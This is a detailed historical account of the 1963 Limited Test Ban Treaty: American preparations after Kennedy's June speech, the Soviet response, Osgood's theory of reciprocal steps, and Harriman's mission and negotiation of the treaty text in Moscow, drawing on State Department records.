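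The United States continued to prepare for atmospheric tests after the speech. At a meeting on 18 June, officials agreed that work on overseas tests could go on, with only a small increase in what they called the "low-noise level" through July. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963), they also judged that a naval airport programme provided "an adequate cover story" for improvements at Johnston Island in the Pacific. On the morning of 21 June, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, spent nearly two hours with other officials discussing which devices to explode in a 1964 atmospheric series, according to his *Office Diary* (1963).

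None of this broke Kennedy's promise, because he had promised only not to test first. But he knew how it might look, and he had told Seaborg that he wanted nothing done before or during the Moscow talks that could damage them if it became public.

The officials who met on 18 June also tentatively decided to schedule no underground test of 50 kilotons or more before 1 September, and asked the commission what problems this would cause the laboratories. This may have been a larger sacrifice than the public halt, but it was secret, so Kennedy could get no credit for it in Moscow.

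The halt carried a political risk. After 1961 many in Washington distrusted any moratorium without controls, and Kennedy was committing himself to one the year before an election. The halt would also have become a greater military disadvantage from the summer of 1964, when the test force was ready and the promise still applied, but the treaty entered into force long before then. Kennedy also kept the promise after the suspicious events near Semipalatinsk in June, which might have given him grounds to abandon it. Khrushchev probably saw the halt as weaker evidence of Kennedy's intentions than Kennedy's willingness to be called an appeaser.

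### The Soviet response

Soviet citizens could seldom read American presidents' statements on foreign policy. In the Office of the Historian's *Airgram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, written after the Cuban missile crisis, American diplomats complained of "practically total censorship" of such statements, although the Soviet press had printed two of Kennedy's at the height of the crisis. But *Pravda* and *Izvestia* published the whole American University speech in Russian, and the Soviets did not jam Western broadcasts of it, including Kennedy's remark that Americans "do not need to jam foreign broadcasts".

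Publication probably also helped Khrushchev with his own officials. He had lost face over the three inspections he had promised them, and he now had something from Kennedy to show them. A secret letter would have been much less useful for this.

In a conversation that the August memorandum dates to "about 14 June", Khrushchev told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that a partial ban might be possible. Spaak passed this on to Washington and NATO. Khrushchev made the offer publicly in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July. He said that because the Western powers were obstructing a ban on all tests, the Soviet Union was willing to conclude one covering tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

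Khrushchev claimed that he had proposed this before and that the West had prevented agreement by demanding large-scale inspection. His account left out that in August 1962 he had refused a treaty requiring no inspection, essentially the kind he was now accepting.

Khrushchev also complicated the offer by linking it, in ambiguous terms, to a non-aggression pact, under which NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would promise not to attack each other. Harriman later told Gromyko that he had first heard of this link in the East Berlin speech, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. Because Khrushchev announced his proposal in public, he could attach a condition that the other side had not discussed with him. Even so, officials in Washington began to take a partial ban considerably more seriously, and Harriman's mission became more important.

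On 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt." According to the State Department's record, he also hoped Kennedy would build on it, and predicted "good dividends" for him personally. Khrushchev plainly liked the speech, but he was talking to the president's envoy after a successful negotiation, so his compliment is weak evidence that the speech had changed his mind about a treaty.

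### Osgood's theory of reciprocal steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had published a theory in 1962 that seemed to explain what happened. In an arms race, each side answers a threat with a slightly larger one. Osgood proposed reversing this process, a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a small conciliatory step that does not endanger its security, invites a response, and carries out the step on schedule whatever the other side does. It then takes a somewhat larger step if its opponent reciprocates, or continues with steps of about the same size if not.

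*Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) set out ten rules for doing this. Throughout the process, a government has to keep enough nuclear and conventional force to defend itself. It should invite a response without dictating one, because an exact demand sounds like a threat and because people become more conciliatory when they reciprocate by choice. It should not mix conciliation with threats, since each makes the other less believable. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood expanded his original criteria over the years and put more emphasis on protection against an opponent who cheats.

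Kennedy followed some of these rules better than others.

| Osgood's rule | Kennedy's conduct |
|---|---|
| Keep the ability to retaliate | The halt left American weapons and forces untouched |
| Announce each step beforehand, as part of a policy of reducing tension | He announced the halt in a speech calling for a "strategy of peace" |
| Invite a response without dictating it | He set a condition: no other state could test in the atmosphere |
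| Persist for a considerable time without a response | He reserved the right to resume if another state tested |
| Choose steps that the opponent can verify | Soviet instruments could detect American atmospheric tests |
| Do not mix conciliation with threats | Officials secretly prepared for a 1964 test series |

Osgood nevertheless considered June to November 1963 the only real trial of the strategy between governments. By his account, Khrushchev welcomed the American initiative on 15 June and announced that he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two sides then exchanged further steps on communications, trade and testing, roughly proportional in importance. Russians called this "the policy of mutual example". Khrushchev may have sacrificed as little with the bomber announcement as Kennedy did with his halt, though. He had preferred missiles to bombers for years,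 and the United States had no inspectors in Soviet factories to check.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni examined the same months in an article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, reprinted in 1970. The Portland magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his explanation of why the exchanges slowed that autumn. Hopes in the West were rising faster than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet government had also begun taking its own initiatives, which forced Washington to either reciprocate or spoil the mood. Etzioni thought the method had worked well enough for the administration to fear losing control of it. Matthew Bunn, writing in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), objects that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson, which would mean the process lasted longer than Etzioni thought.

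It is unclear whether Kennedy was conducting an experiment. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but Kennedy may not have read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. These doubts make 1963 a poor test of a sustained, deliberate strategy, but they do not refute the theory, since a conciliatory step might work on an opponent even if the leader taking it had never read Osgood.

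Some of the apparent responses to the speech had other causes. Negotiators must already have been working on the hotline between Washington and Moscow when Kennedy gave the speech, because he mentioned the "proposed arrangement for a direct line" in it. Supporters of the theory still count the hotline as a result of the speech, since the two governments agreed on it ten days later. Roger Hilsman, an official in Kennedy's State Department, attributed the wider thaw to Khrushchev's underlying problems. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he listed the Soviet Union's strategic weakness, its dispute with China and the competing demands on its limited resources. Hilsman argued that these problems had led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba and remained after he took them out. With only one such episode, it is hard to separate the effect of the speech from the pressures already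 pushing Khrushchev towards an agreement.

According to Bidgood, the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler raises a different problem. A government that behaves well when the stakes are low may still cheat when they are higher, because it has more to gain. The goodwill of that summer did not persuade Khrushchev to admit inspectors to check on underground tests, or Kennedy to do without them.

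## Choosing the envoy, the team and the instructions

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June 1963, before he had settled what he wanted from them. In the next five weeks he had to choose an envoy, give him a staff and tell him what to ask for. He already had a draft treaty from the previous summer, but several of the officials involved, including the envoy, did not think a test ban mattered very much.

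### Harriman or McCloy

In April the U.S. Department of State had told its ambassador in Moscow that the proposed "senior representatives" could be either special envoys or the foreign ministers, Rusk and Lord Home. By 13 June Kennedy had picked Harriman. The Office of the Historian's August memorandum mentions "some thought of sending McCloy" but does not give Kennedy's reasons for deciding against him, so one can only infer them from what each man had to offer.

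John McCloy knew more about disarmament. As Kennedy's disarmament adviser in 1961, he had set up a panel of experts on the test ban. According to the U.S. Department of State, the panel acknowledged that a ban could hinder American weapons development, asked the government to weigh that against other risks, and recommended new tests if the Geneva talks made no timely progress. McCloy had also negotiated with Soviet officials. The State Department's document list *July 1961* shows him in Moscow that summer for bilateral disarmament talks, which led to a joint statement of principles in September. He had no department to defend, and the Hoover Institution describes him as an elder statesman with credentials in both parties, which would have helped in a Senate where Kennedy needed two thirds of the votes.

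Harriman had known Soviet leaders for much longer. He went to Moscow with Winston Churchill in August 1942, and had met Stalin twice by the time Roosevelt made him ambassador there in October 1943, according to EBSCO's *William Averell Harriman*. He also knew Khrushchev, whom he interviewed in Moscow on a private visit in June 1959 and met again two days later at an embassy lunch, according to the State Department. Harriman had run the department's Far Eastern bureau until April 1963, which mattered because Kennedy wanted someone to sound out Khrushchev about China.

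Harriman was formally less independent than McCloy because he was a serving under secretary of state, but he was unlikely to defer to the department's specialists. He had been a cabinet secretary and governor of New York, and ADST notes that he had twice sought the Democratic nomination for president. That career also made him a partisan figure, and McCloy would have been easier to defend to Republicans.

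Kennedy seems to have cared more about understanding Khrushchev than about reassuring the Senate, at least at this stage. Harriman saw the job the same way. According to Seaborg's diary, Harriman said at the White House on 21 June that the whole question was a major political problem for Khrushchev and that one of his own objectives should be to identify that problem. Kennedy still had McCloy's advice. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* lists McCloy among those who discussed Harriman's instructions with the president in late July.

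### Four possible aims

On 13 June Harriman joined a meeting of officials working under the Committee of Principals, the cabinet-level group on arms control. Foster and his deputy Adrian Fisher came from the arms control agency, Bundy and Kaysen from the White House, Paul Nitze from the Defense Department, and General Wheeler from the Joint Chiefs. According to the Office of the Historian, they considered four aims for the Moscow talks: a comprehensive test ban, a "non-diffusion" agreement against spreading nuclear weapons to more countries, a partial test ban, and a non-aggression pact.

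The Defense Department wanted to push for non-diffusion, backed by inducements and sanctions. One of its officials, Arthur Barber, also saw this as a way to move the government away from the comprehensive test ban, which the Joint Chiefs opposed. The group spent more time on non-diffusion than on anything else.

Thompson, the former ambassador in Moscow, raised the partial ban. He and Rusk had apparently already tried the idea on Dobrynin, telling him that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons, that the Soviet Union could catch up under an atmospheric treaty, and that such a treaty would help stop other countries from getting the bomb. There was also talk of a tacit understanding that Washington would not conduct underground tests unless it decided that Moscow had overdone its own. The memorandum's author had two records of this, one in which Thompson had already told the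 Soviet side and another in which he only could tell them. If he had told them, an American had again given a Soviet official an informal assurance about testing without an agreed text, seven months after Dean's talk with Kuznetsov. The author thought this might explain later pressure in Washington to go slow on underground testing, and any Soviet reluctance to go further.

Harriman was not optimistic. He said that if the Americans expected a refusal on non-diffusion, they should either cancel the trip or treat it as a propaganda exercise. He had always considered the test ban "merely a star on the stage of events." Others thought even less of a partial ban, because they saw its main purpose as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and doubted it would do anything to achieve that.

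A month before Harriman left for Moscow, the treaty he brought home was among the less popular options in Washington. Officials took it more seriously after Khrushchev offered it in East Berlin on 2 July. Khrushchev largely chose the mission's aim, and the Americans could accept his offer because they already had a draft.

### What Harriman could offer

Kennedy spent the following weeks asking questions that his government had not answered. On 21 June he asked what the Soviet Union could gain from five to seven years of secret underground testing. Bundy cited a paper in which William Penney, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority, concluded that such tests could not change the strategic balance. Nitze replied that it depended on how one defined strategic balance. McNamara admitted that the Americans had no agreed paper of their own but expected one by the middle of the next week.

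The same meeting limited what Harriman could do about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy suggested giving up the multilateral force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. The Soviet government disliked the plan because West Germans would serve in the fleet. Bundy wanted to keep the plan as a bargaining point. Rusk said the allies were too deeply involved for the United States to consider abandoning it for now, and he changed the draft negotiating paper accordingly. This left Harriman with little to trade for a non-diffusion agreement.

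China was the most delicate subject. When Kennedy asked how to handle it, Foster answered, in Seaborg's paraphrase, that if Washington and Moscow could get together, they could deal with the Chinese, "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Bundy thought the Russians might insist that China stop developing nuclear weapons. Nobody could put such ideas in a widely circulated paper, and they help explain why the Americans later wanted Harriman to raise China with Khrushchev alone.

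On 8 July the Committee of Principals met to consider proposals for much deeper disarmament, including cuts of 50 to 75 percent in missiles and bombers. McNamara objected strongly, and the officials reached so little agreement that Rusk suggested Harriman should say, if pressed, that the matter was under study. They did have a list of smaller subjects that he could discuss. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* includes:

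- scrapping some American B-47 and Soviet Badger bombers
- ending the production of nuclear material for weapons
- exchanging military missions and announcing manoeuvres in advance
- controls on military spending
- a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit
- nuclear-free zones, particularly in Latin America.

Harriman asked about adding Africa. Rusk remarked that he had a great deal to talk about.

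The next day, at a White House meeting, General Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked for another study of whether an atmospheric ban would benefit the United States. Kennedy replied that the standing American position was that it would. McNamara thought a formal discussion would be undesirable at that point, and Kennedy agreed. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* includes Seaborg's notes of the exchange. Kennedy was probably right that reopening the question two days before departure would have wrecked the preparations. But by leaving it closed, he sent Harriman to Moscow with a fallback position that Taylor had just questioned.

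The written instructions of 10 July told Harriman to negotiate a test ban and explore several other subjects. According to the U.S. Department of State's summary, he was to try first for a comprehensive ban, although Kennedy thought the Soviet government unlikely to accept one, and otherwise for the three-environment ban. He was also to keep stressing the connection between a test ban and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and to find out Soviet intentions on matters such as nuclear-free zones and weapons in orbit. Exploring a subject committed nobody, so the departments did not have to agree on an American position first.

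Harriman's main instruction was largely the same as the one Dean had received in August 1962, which was to offer a comprehensive treaty in Geneva and, if that failed, suggest a three-environment one. Harriman also took the same text. Goodby, who had drafted it with his colleague Thomas Pickering, told ADST that they went through five drafts with the British before showing it to the Defense Department. Harriman therefore seems to have had about as much room on the central question as Dean had. The big change was in what Khrushchev would accept, and Harriman used the fallback on the first day of the talks.

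### The party of 11 July

Harriman left Washington with nine people. The sources for their posts are the State Department's *List of Persons* and the notes to his telegram from London. The last column is partly inference.

| Member | Post | Function on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Fisher | Deputy director, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Drafting the treaty |
| Carl Kaysen | Deputy national security adviser | Link to the president |
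| William Tyler | Assistant secretary of state for European affairs | Soviet and allied politics |
| John McNaughton | General counsel, Defense Department | Drafting the treaty, defence interests |
| Franklin Long | Assistant director for science and technology, arms control agency | Scientific advice |
| Frank Cash | Officer in charge of German political affairs, State Department | Germany and Berlin |
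| Alexander Akalovsky | Political affairs division, arms control agency | Interpreting, record of earlier talks |
| Neville Nordness | Public affairs adviser, arms control agency | Press |
| Frank Press | Consultant, arms control agency | Seismology |

Harriman's staff could have handled a broader negotiation than the one that took place. Press, a seismologist, would have been essential if Khrushchev had still been willing to discuss inspection. Cash was there because any non-aggression pact would affect West Germany and Berlin. Akalovsky had interpreted for Kennedy in Vienna. He had also been Dean's aide at the disputed meeting with Kuznetsov in November 1962, so Harriman had a witness if anyone in Moscow brought up Dean's supposed offer again.

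Five of the party's nine members worked for the arms control agency. The Joint Chiefs, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA had all sent people to the meeting on 8 July, but neither they nor Congress had a representative in the party. McNaughton represented the Defense Department, but he was a civilian lawyer who worked for McNamara.

It is hard to show that the American delegation was small. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman listed six advisers on his side of the table, including Foy Kohler, the resident ambassador. Hailsham had five and Gromyko ten, including Tsarapkin, who had represented the Soviet Union in Geneva. Robert Martin recalled to ADST that the Geneva disarmament committee allowed each delegation four chairs. The Americans therefore had more people at the table in Moscow than they had seats in Geneva, though the number of seats is weak evidence of how many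 staff a delegation had.

The smaller size of the Moscow talks cannot explain much of the difference in speed, because the three nuclear powers also met on their own in Geneva about the test ban, apart from the full committee of 17 delegations. The mix of people may matter more. Pickering, who served in Geneva, remembered diplomats, scientists and military officers who "weren't sure what to make of all of this". Harriman brought a member of the White House staff and no military officers.

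Duncan Wilson, a Foreign Office official on Hailsham's delegation, later described the talks to an American friend, whose account is in *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*. Wilson said London had expected Harriman to bring only a few people, had planned its own team accordingly, and was "stunned" by the strength of the American team. He believed the Americans had concentrated on the talks for the whole month before.

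### A day in London

Harriman stopped in London on 12 July to agree tactics with the British. According to Barnett, Hailsham had little more than a couple of hours of briefing before Moscow, and Wilson was dismayed by his indifference to preparation. Wilson had clearly lost patience with Hailsham, his own minister, so he may have exaggerated.

That morning Hailsham raised questions about the three-environment draft of August 1962, but Harriman insisted on presenting it to Khrushchev. Hailsham then conceded that, on a ban of this kind, his orders were to go along with the two larger powers. According to the U.S. Department of State, Macmillan asked Harriman to stay behind after lunch and went slightly further, promising to instruct Hailsham to support the American position on any point of disagreement. They discussed the example of a Soviet demand for a moratorium on underground tests, which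 Kennedy had already refused.

This was a remarkable concession from a government that had done much to bring about the talks. Harriman therefore did not have to negotiate with Hailsham and Gromyko at the same time. Britain had also done much of its bargaining already, through Goodby's five drafts and Macmillan's letters to Kennedy.

Harriman settled the order of business with Lord Home and the American ambassador, David Bruce. The test ban would come first, then the spread of nuclear weapons, and last the non-aggression pact. They agreed to make every effort to get a test ban that did not depend on the pact. In the afternoon the British accepted that any non-aggression arrangement would have to guarantee Western access to Berlin. Macmillan suggested replacing the word "pact" with one the West Germans might find easier to accept.

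Macmillan wanted a summit meeting if there was an agreement to conclude. But he saw that waiting for a summit could delay the test ban, and agreed that they should try to conclude the ban on its own. He would press strongly for a summit only if there was no other way to get a treaty. He also offered to arrange whatever special terms might persuade France to join.

Finally, Macmillan agreed that Harriman should discuss China with Khrushchev without Hailsham because the subject was so sensitive, and he volunteered to keep Hailsham out of discussions of Laos and Cuba as well. Britain was formally an equal party in Moscow, but Hailsham would miss the conversations in which Khrushchev was most likely to explain what else he wanted from Washington.

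### The "Ban" cables

Harriman's reports to Washington on the London meetings were marked "Eyes Only—Ban". The U.S. Department of State explains that "Ban" was an indicator for the test ban talks that meant special restricted handling and distribution.

Harriman had seen what happened without such a rule. In 1959, Joseph Alsop and Harry Schwartz published information from his talks with Khrushchev in the Washington Post and The New York Times while he was still travelling. The State Department notes that much of its file for July 1959 concerns the leak. A similar leak from Moscow in 1963 could have alarmed the West Germans about the non-aggression pact, or given Senate opponents a draft to attack before Harriman had finished it.

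The department's explanation does not name the people who could read the cables. The best clue is who attended Kennedy's meetings on Harriman's instructions in late July. The State Department has published memoranda with attendance lists for two of these meetings under the same title. Rusk, his deputy George Ball, Thompson, Foster, Bundy and Bromley Smith of the National Security Council staff were at both. McCone, the director of the CIA, was at one, along with McCloy and Sorensen. The second memorandum also lists Edward Murrow, the head of the information agency, and two more State Department officials. It records that someone handed Kennedy a cable about a remark Mrs Gromyko had made on the treaty over dinner.

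Neither list includes a military officer, anyone from the Atomic Energy Commission or McNamara. People absent from a meeting may still have seen the cables, and McNamara at least approved a sentence in the revised instructions of 18 July, according to Smith's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. The Joint Chiefs were also following events. The State Department's *July 1963*, another list of documents, includes a memorandum of 16 July giving McNamara their views on Khrushchev's proposal.

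### What a small team could not supply

The main advantage of Harriman's team was that it included the people who would write the treaty. Wilson singled out Fisher and McNaughton as experienced treaty draftsmen, and thought Kaysen's position in the White House gave the team something the British could not match. With these three present, Harriman could work out new wording on the spot and have a fair idea whether Kennedy would accept it. None of the three was there to defend the interests of the weapons laboratories or the armed services.

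This left Harriman short of technical advice. The American draft contained a peaceful-uses clause, which would have allowed agreed nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the programme to develop such explosions, but Harriman had nobody from the commission with him when he had to decide how much the clause was worth. In late July, Kennedy and his advisers also worried that opponents would misread the phrase "or any other nuclear explosion" in the treaty's first article, and Rusk and Harriman later had to assure the Joint Chiefs that the treaty did not forbid using nuclear weapons in war. A military officer on the team might have spotted this problem earlier, though McNaughton, a Defense Department lawyer, had every opportunity to do so.

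Leaving the Joint Chiefs at home was the greater risk, because senators would want to hear from them. On 27 July, two days after the negotiators initialled the text, Taylor sent Rusk a list of political questions that the Chiefs wanted answered before congressional hearings. Three days later officials decided to wait for the Chiefs' formal paper, due on 14 August, according to the State Department's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*. The State Department's *August 1963* records that the Chiefs noted concerns in their statement of 12 August but supported ratification. By then Kennedy, who had kept the military out of the Moscow talks, had had to negotiate with the Chiefs in Washington. He had spoken to each of them individually and had backed their demand for a vigorous programme of underground tests.

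## Eleven days of negotiation in Moscow

Harriman and Hailsham were in Moscow by 14 July 1963, met Khrushchev the next afternoon, and negotiated with the Soviet side almost every day until the 25th. Inspections had divided the three governments for years, but they took up only part of the opening meeting. Harriman spent far longer on the right to leave the treaty, a non-aggression pact he had no authority to conclude, and finally whether the government in Taiwan could join the treaty. Most of the record comes from cables that Harriman's team sent home within a day or so of each session. They report Gromyko's arguments at length, but only those he chose to make in the talks.

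### The first afternoon

Khrushchev met the two envoys in his Kremlin office from 3 pm to 6.20 pm on 15 July, after a long meeting with Hailsham that morning. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened with four subjects: a test ban, a non-aggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty. Khrushchev joked that they might settle them all before dinner, and Gromyko pointed out that dinner was four hours away, which left an hour for each.

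Khrushchev then withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. He still wanted a comprehensive ban and would accept black boxes, but he would not agree to any inspections, so he saw no point in discussing numbers or procedures. A three-environment ban needed no inspection, and he was ready to sign one if the Western governments were.

Harriman tried only briefly to change Khrushchev's mind about inspection. He said that American scientists still considered it necessary for identifying underground tests, and suggested that the scientists who had come with the Western teams meet their Soviet colleagues. Khrushchev thought this would produce only a polite exchange of views, since the treaty now under discussion did not cover underground tests. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and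 not the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room. Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Harriman said he saw no real value in a long argument and agreed to discuss a three-environment ban as a first step towards a comprehensive one. He had moved to his fallback position within one meeting. He could have pressed harder to find out whether Khrushchev was bluffing, but Khrushchev had not raised his offer all year and had just withdrawn it. Kennedy's instructions had also anticipated this result. Another week on the subject probably would not have gained Harriman anything.

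The decision took much less than three hours. Khrushchev also proposed freezing military budgets and placing control posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields to prevent surprise attacks. He then talked at length about fertiliser, on which he had just been preparing a report, and complained about an American embargo on pipe.

### The Soviet and Western drafts

Khrushchev handed the envoys a draft test ban and a draft non-aggression pact, and asked whether they wanted to read them before signing. Harriman gave him the Western test ban draft of 27 August 1962. He later recommended this draft because it was longer and "more imposing", which he thought would impress the public.

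The Soviet test ban draft was short. It prohibited nuclear weapon tests in the three environments, referred to France, and connected the treaty to general and complete disarmament in its preamble. It had no withdrawal clause and no provision for peaceful explosions.

The Western draft had a preamble and six articles. Article I banned tests in the three environments, and explosions anywhere else, including underground, if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. It also forbade helping other countries to test. Article II was the peaceful-uses clause and Article III was the withdrawal clause. The remaining articles dealt with amendments, with ratification and the admission of new parties, and with the languages of the official text.

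On 16 July Gromyko and the envoys began comparing the drafts. Gromyko accepted the rule on debris, the ban on helping others, the requirement that all three original parties approve any amendment, and entry into force after ratification. He rejected the peaceful-uses and withdrawal clauses. By the end of his first session, the two sides agreed on most of the Western draft. Much of the credit for this speed goes to the American and British officials who had written that draft the year before.

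Hailsham noticed a gap in the Soviet draft that day. It banned only weapon tests, so read literally, it let any country carry out nuclear explosions for civil engineering anywhere. The Western draft allowed such explosions only under special conditions, so the Soviet text was more permissive, even though Gromyko wanted fewer exceptions for peaceful explosions. On 17 July the drafters closed the gap by extending Article I to "any other nuclear explosion", a phrase that later worried the White House.

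### Principals, drafters and Khrushchev

At the first meeting, Hailsham asked Khrushchev how they should separate questions for lawyers from questions that needed political authority. Khrushchev told the envoys to work out the main provisions with Gromyko and come back to him with anything they couldn't resolve, which kept him available without his having to attend.

Gromyko suggested that he and the envoys meet without a chairman or strict procedure. Harriman proposed a drafting committee, and Gromyko agreed that it should work on points the principals had already settled in substance. According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, the committee consisted of Tsarapkin with five colleagues, Fisher with McNaughton and Akalovsky, and Darwin for the British. The committee usually met in the late morning and the principals met at 3 pm, so the principals could rule on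 a disagreement a few hours after the drafters found it.

The committee agreed on almost all of Article I at its first meeting, on 17 July. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher sent Washington the text with the only disputed words in brackets. Those words concerned the exception for peaceful explosions, which was a matter for the principals.

The preamble took longer. Harriman was willing to mention general and complete disarmament, but wanted to add language about peacekeeping institutions from the principles McCloy had negotiated with the Soviet Union in 1961. Gromyko objected that this would introduce conditions. Hailsham suggested a separate committee of political specialists, but Harriman preferred to use the existing one. On 19 July the Americans offered a compromise preamble built from acceptable parts of the Soviet draft. Harriman and Fisher called it a "package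 deal" in *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19*. The next day Gromyko accepted the preamble's reference to disarmament in accordance with United Nations objectives.

The principals sometimes did the drafting themselves. On 19 July Gromyko circulated a complete treaty text, in which he had added a sentence to the rule on underground explosions that leak debris. Hailsham called the sentence "unintelligible", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Gromyko explained that such an explosion was neither fully underground nor fully in the atmosphere. He wanted to make clear how a later treaty would apply to it, since one that covered only underground tests might miss it. Harriman replied that one treaty should not lay down the contents of another, and that Washington had studied every phrase of the article for months.

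The negotiators returned to the sentence on 22 July and argued about it at length. During a short recess, the Americans and British wrote a replacement saying that the rule was without prejudice to a future treaty banning all tests, including those underground. Gromyko accepted it with small changes, but Harriman still needed Washington's approval. Gromyko also wanted the article to cover explosions under lakes and other inland waters, and Harriman accepted the Soviet wording because none of the parties intended to conduct such tests.

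Harriman spoke to Khrushchev again on 21 July, but he and Gromyko settled the disputed articles in their own talks. Gromyko was presumably reporting to Khrushchev throughout. On the evening of 17 July, Harriman told Washington that Gromyko's attitude the next day would reveal Khrushchev's reactions.

### A way out in exchange for peaceful explosions

The negotiators took a week to settle the withdrawal clause. Its history shows the detailed work they did alongside their general policy discussions.

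Harriman began on 16 July by defending both clauses that Gromyko disliked. Article II allowed peaceful explosions in two ways, with the unanimous consent of the three original parties or under a more complicated procedure that the Western governments had not yet presented. Gromyko said that the treaty would already leave underground explosions lawful, and that a second exception would reduce its value in the eyes of the public. Harriman offered to give up the complicated procedure if Gromyko accepted unanimous consent. Gromyko refused, even though unanimous consent would have given Moscow a veto over every explosion under the article.

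On withdrawal, Gromyko acknowledged that circumstances might force any government to reconsider its position, but asked why the treaty should "relish this possibility". Hailsham agreed that it was hard to discuss divorce at a wedding, but pointed out that the Soviet government had already reserved the right to reconsider if France went on testing. He argued that the parties should write down any such exceptions they had in mind, and that a clause requiring notice would at least prevent a sudden departure.

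Harriman said Washington might feel differently about the clause if the Soviet Union could promise that China would join within a reasonable time. Gromyko could give no assurances about China.

By now Harriman was planning to give up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for the other. Washington had approved the idea on 16 July, according to the notes to Harriman's cable of 17 July, on the understanding that the parties might later restore the clause by amending the treaty. In a further message, Washington asked him to try to save the unanimous-consent provision, which would win support in Congress. He replied that he had tried and failed.

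Harriman made the offer on the afternoon of 17 July. He told Gromyko that a withdrawal clause was "absolutely essential" and more important than peaceful uses, but that he could change its wording and even call it a "duration clause". His new text began with the expectation that the treaty would last indefinitely and that all states would join. A party could reconsider if another party broke the treaty or any other state did what the treaty prohibited. That party would have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, and the notice had to come between 60 and 120 days after the event.

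Gromyko thought the substance had not changed. He then asked whether the United States would drop Article II, and Harriman said he believed it could if Gromyko accepted the withdrawal article. When Gromyko asked whether the Senate might object to a treaty without a withdrawal article, Harriman called this an understatement and said approval might be impossible.

Harriman told Gromyko that the withdrawal clause mattered more than the one on peaceful uses, which revealed that he would give up the latter. He may have lost his last chance of keeping part of Article II. But the next day Gromyko, who had opposed any withdrawal clause, read out one of his own, on the understanding that the peaceful uses clause had been dropped. The remaining dispute was about wording.

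Gromyko's version treated withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty and allowed it in "extraordinary circumstances", with advance notice. He pointed out that it cast suspicion on no one because it did not mention violators. Harriman found it "very interesting" at first sight, but Washington was less pleased. In guidance sent after the session of 19 July, the U.S. Department of State told the team to "sit tight", because any party could cancel such a treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. The department said that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty, but has a right to withdraw only in limited cases or where the treaty provides for it. It suggested that Fisher and McNaughton ease tensions with an "informal and discursive discussion" of this distinction.

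The talks had become tense on 19 July because Harriman, on earlier instructions, had insisted that only a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments could justify withdrawal. He also wanted a time limit, so that nobody could withdraw over an explosion in the distant past. Gromyko said this still pointed a finger at a possible violator. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that Harriman reacted sharply and hinted that the talks might break down over the issue. Gromyko complained that he was being told to accept a position or have no agreement, which Harriman denied.

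Hailsham then asked whether Gromyko would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even in language that did not imply a violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko replied, but he added that broader language would cover explosions and that everyone at the table would understand that it referred to them. The two sides therefore wanted a clause for much the same purpose, but Gromyko objected to the words Harriman needed to satisfy the Senate.

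On 20 July Harriman replaced "prohibited environments" with "three environments previously described", which Gromyko called a very minor change. Gromyko then proposed a better change, requiring the extraordinary circumstances to be "related to the contents of the treaty". Officials discussed the treaty in Washington on 21 July, and the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) treats a withdrawal clause of this kind as acceptable.

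The negotiators finished the clause on 22 July without changing a word of the Russian. Harriman proposed changing the English translation of two terms, from "contents" to "subject matter" and from "extraordinary circumstances" to "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The final article, reproduced in Hansard (1963), gives the treaty unlimited duration and lets each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interest of its country".

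| Version | Grounds for withdrawal | Notice and time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Western draft, August 1962 | Referred to violation of the treaty | Notice required |
| Harriman, 17 July | A party breaks the treaty, or another state does what it prohibits | At least 60 days, given 60 to 120 days after the event |
| Gromyko, 18 July | "Extraordinary circumstances" | 90 days |
| Harriman, 19 July | A nuclear explosion in a prohibited environment | Adds a time limit for citing the explosion |
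| Gromyko, 20 July | Extraordinary circumstances related to the treaty's contents | No dispute recorded |
| Final text | "Extraordinary events" related to its subject matter that jeopardise a country's supreme interest | Three months |

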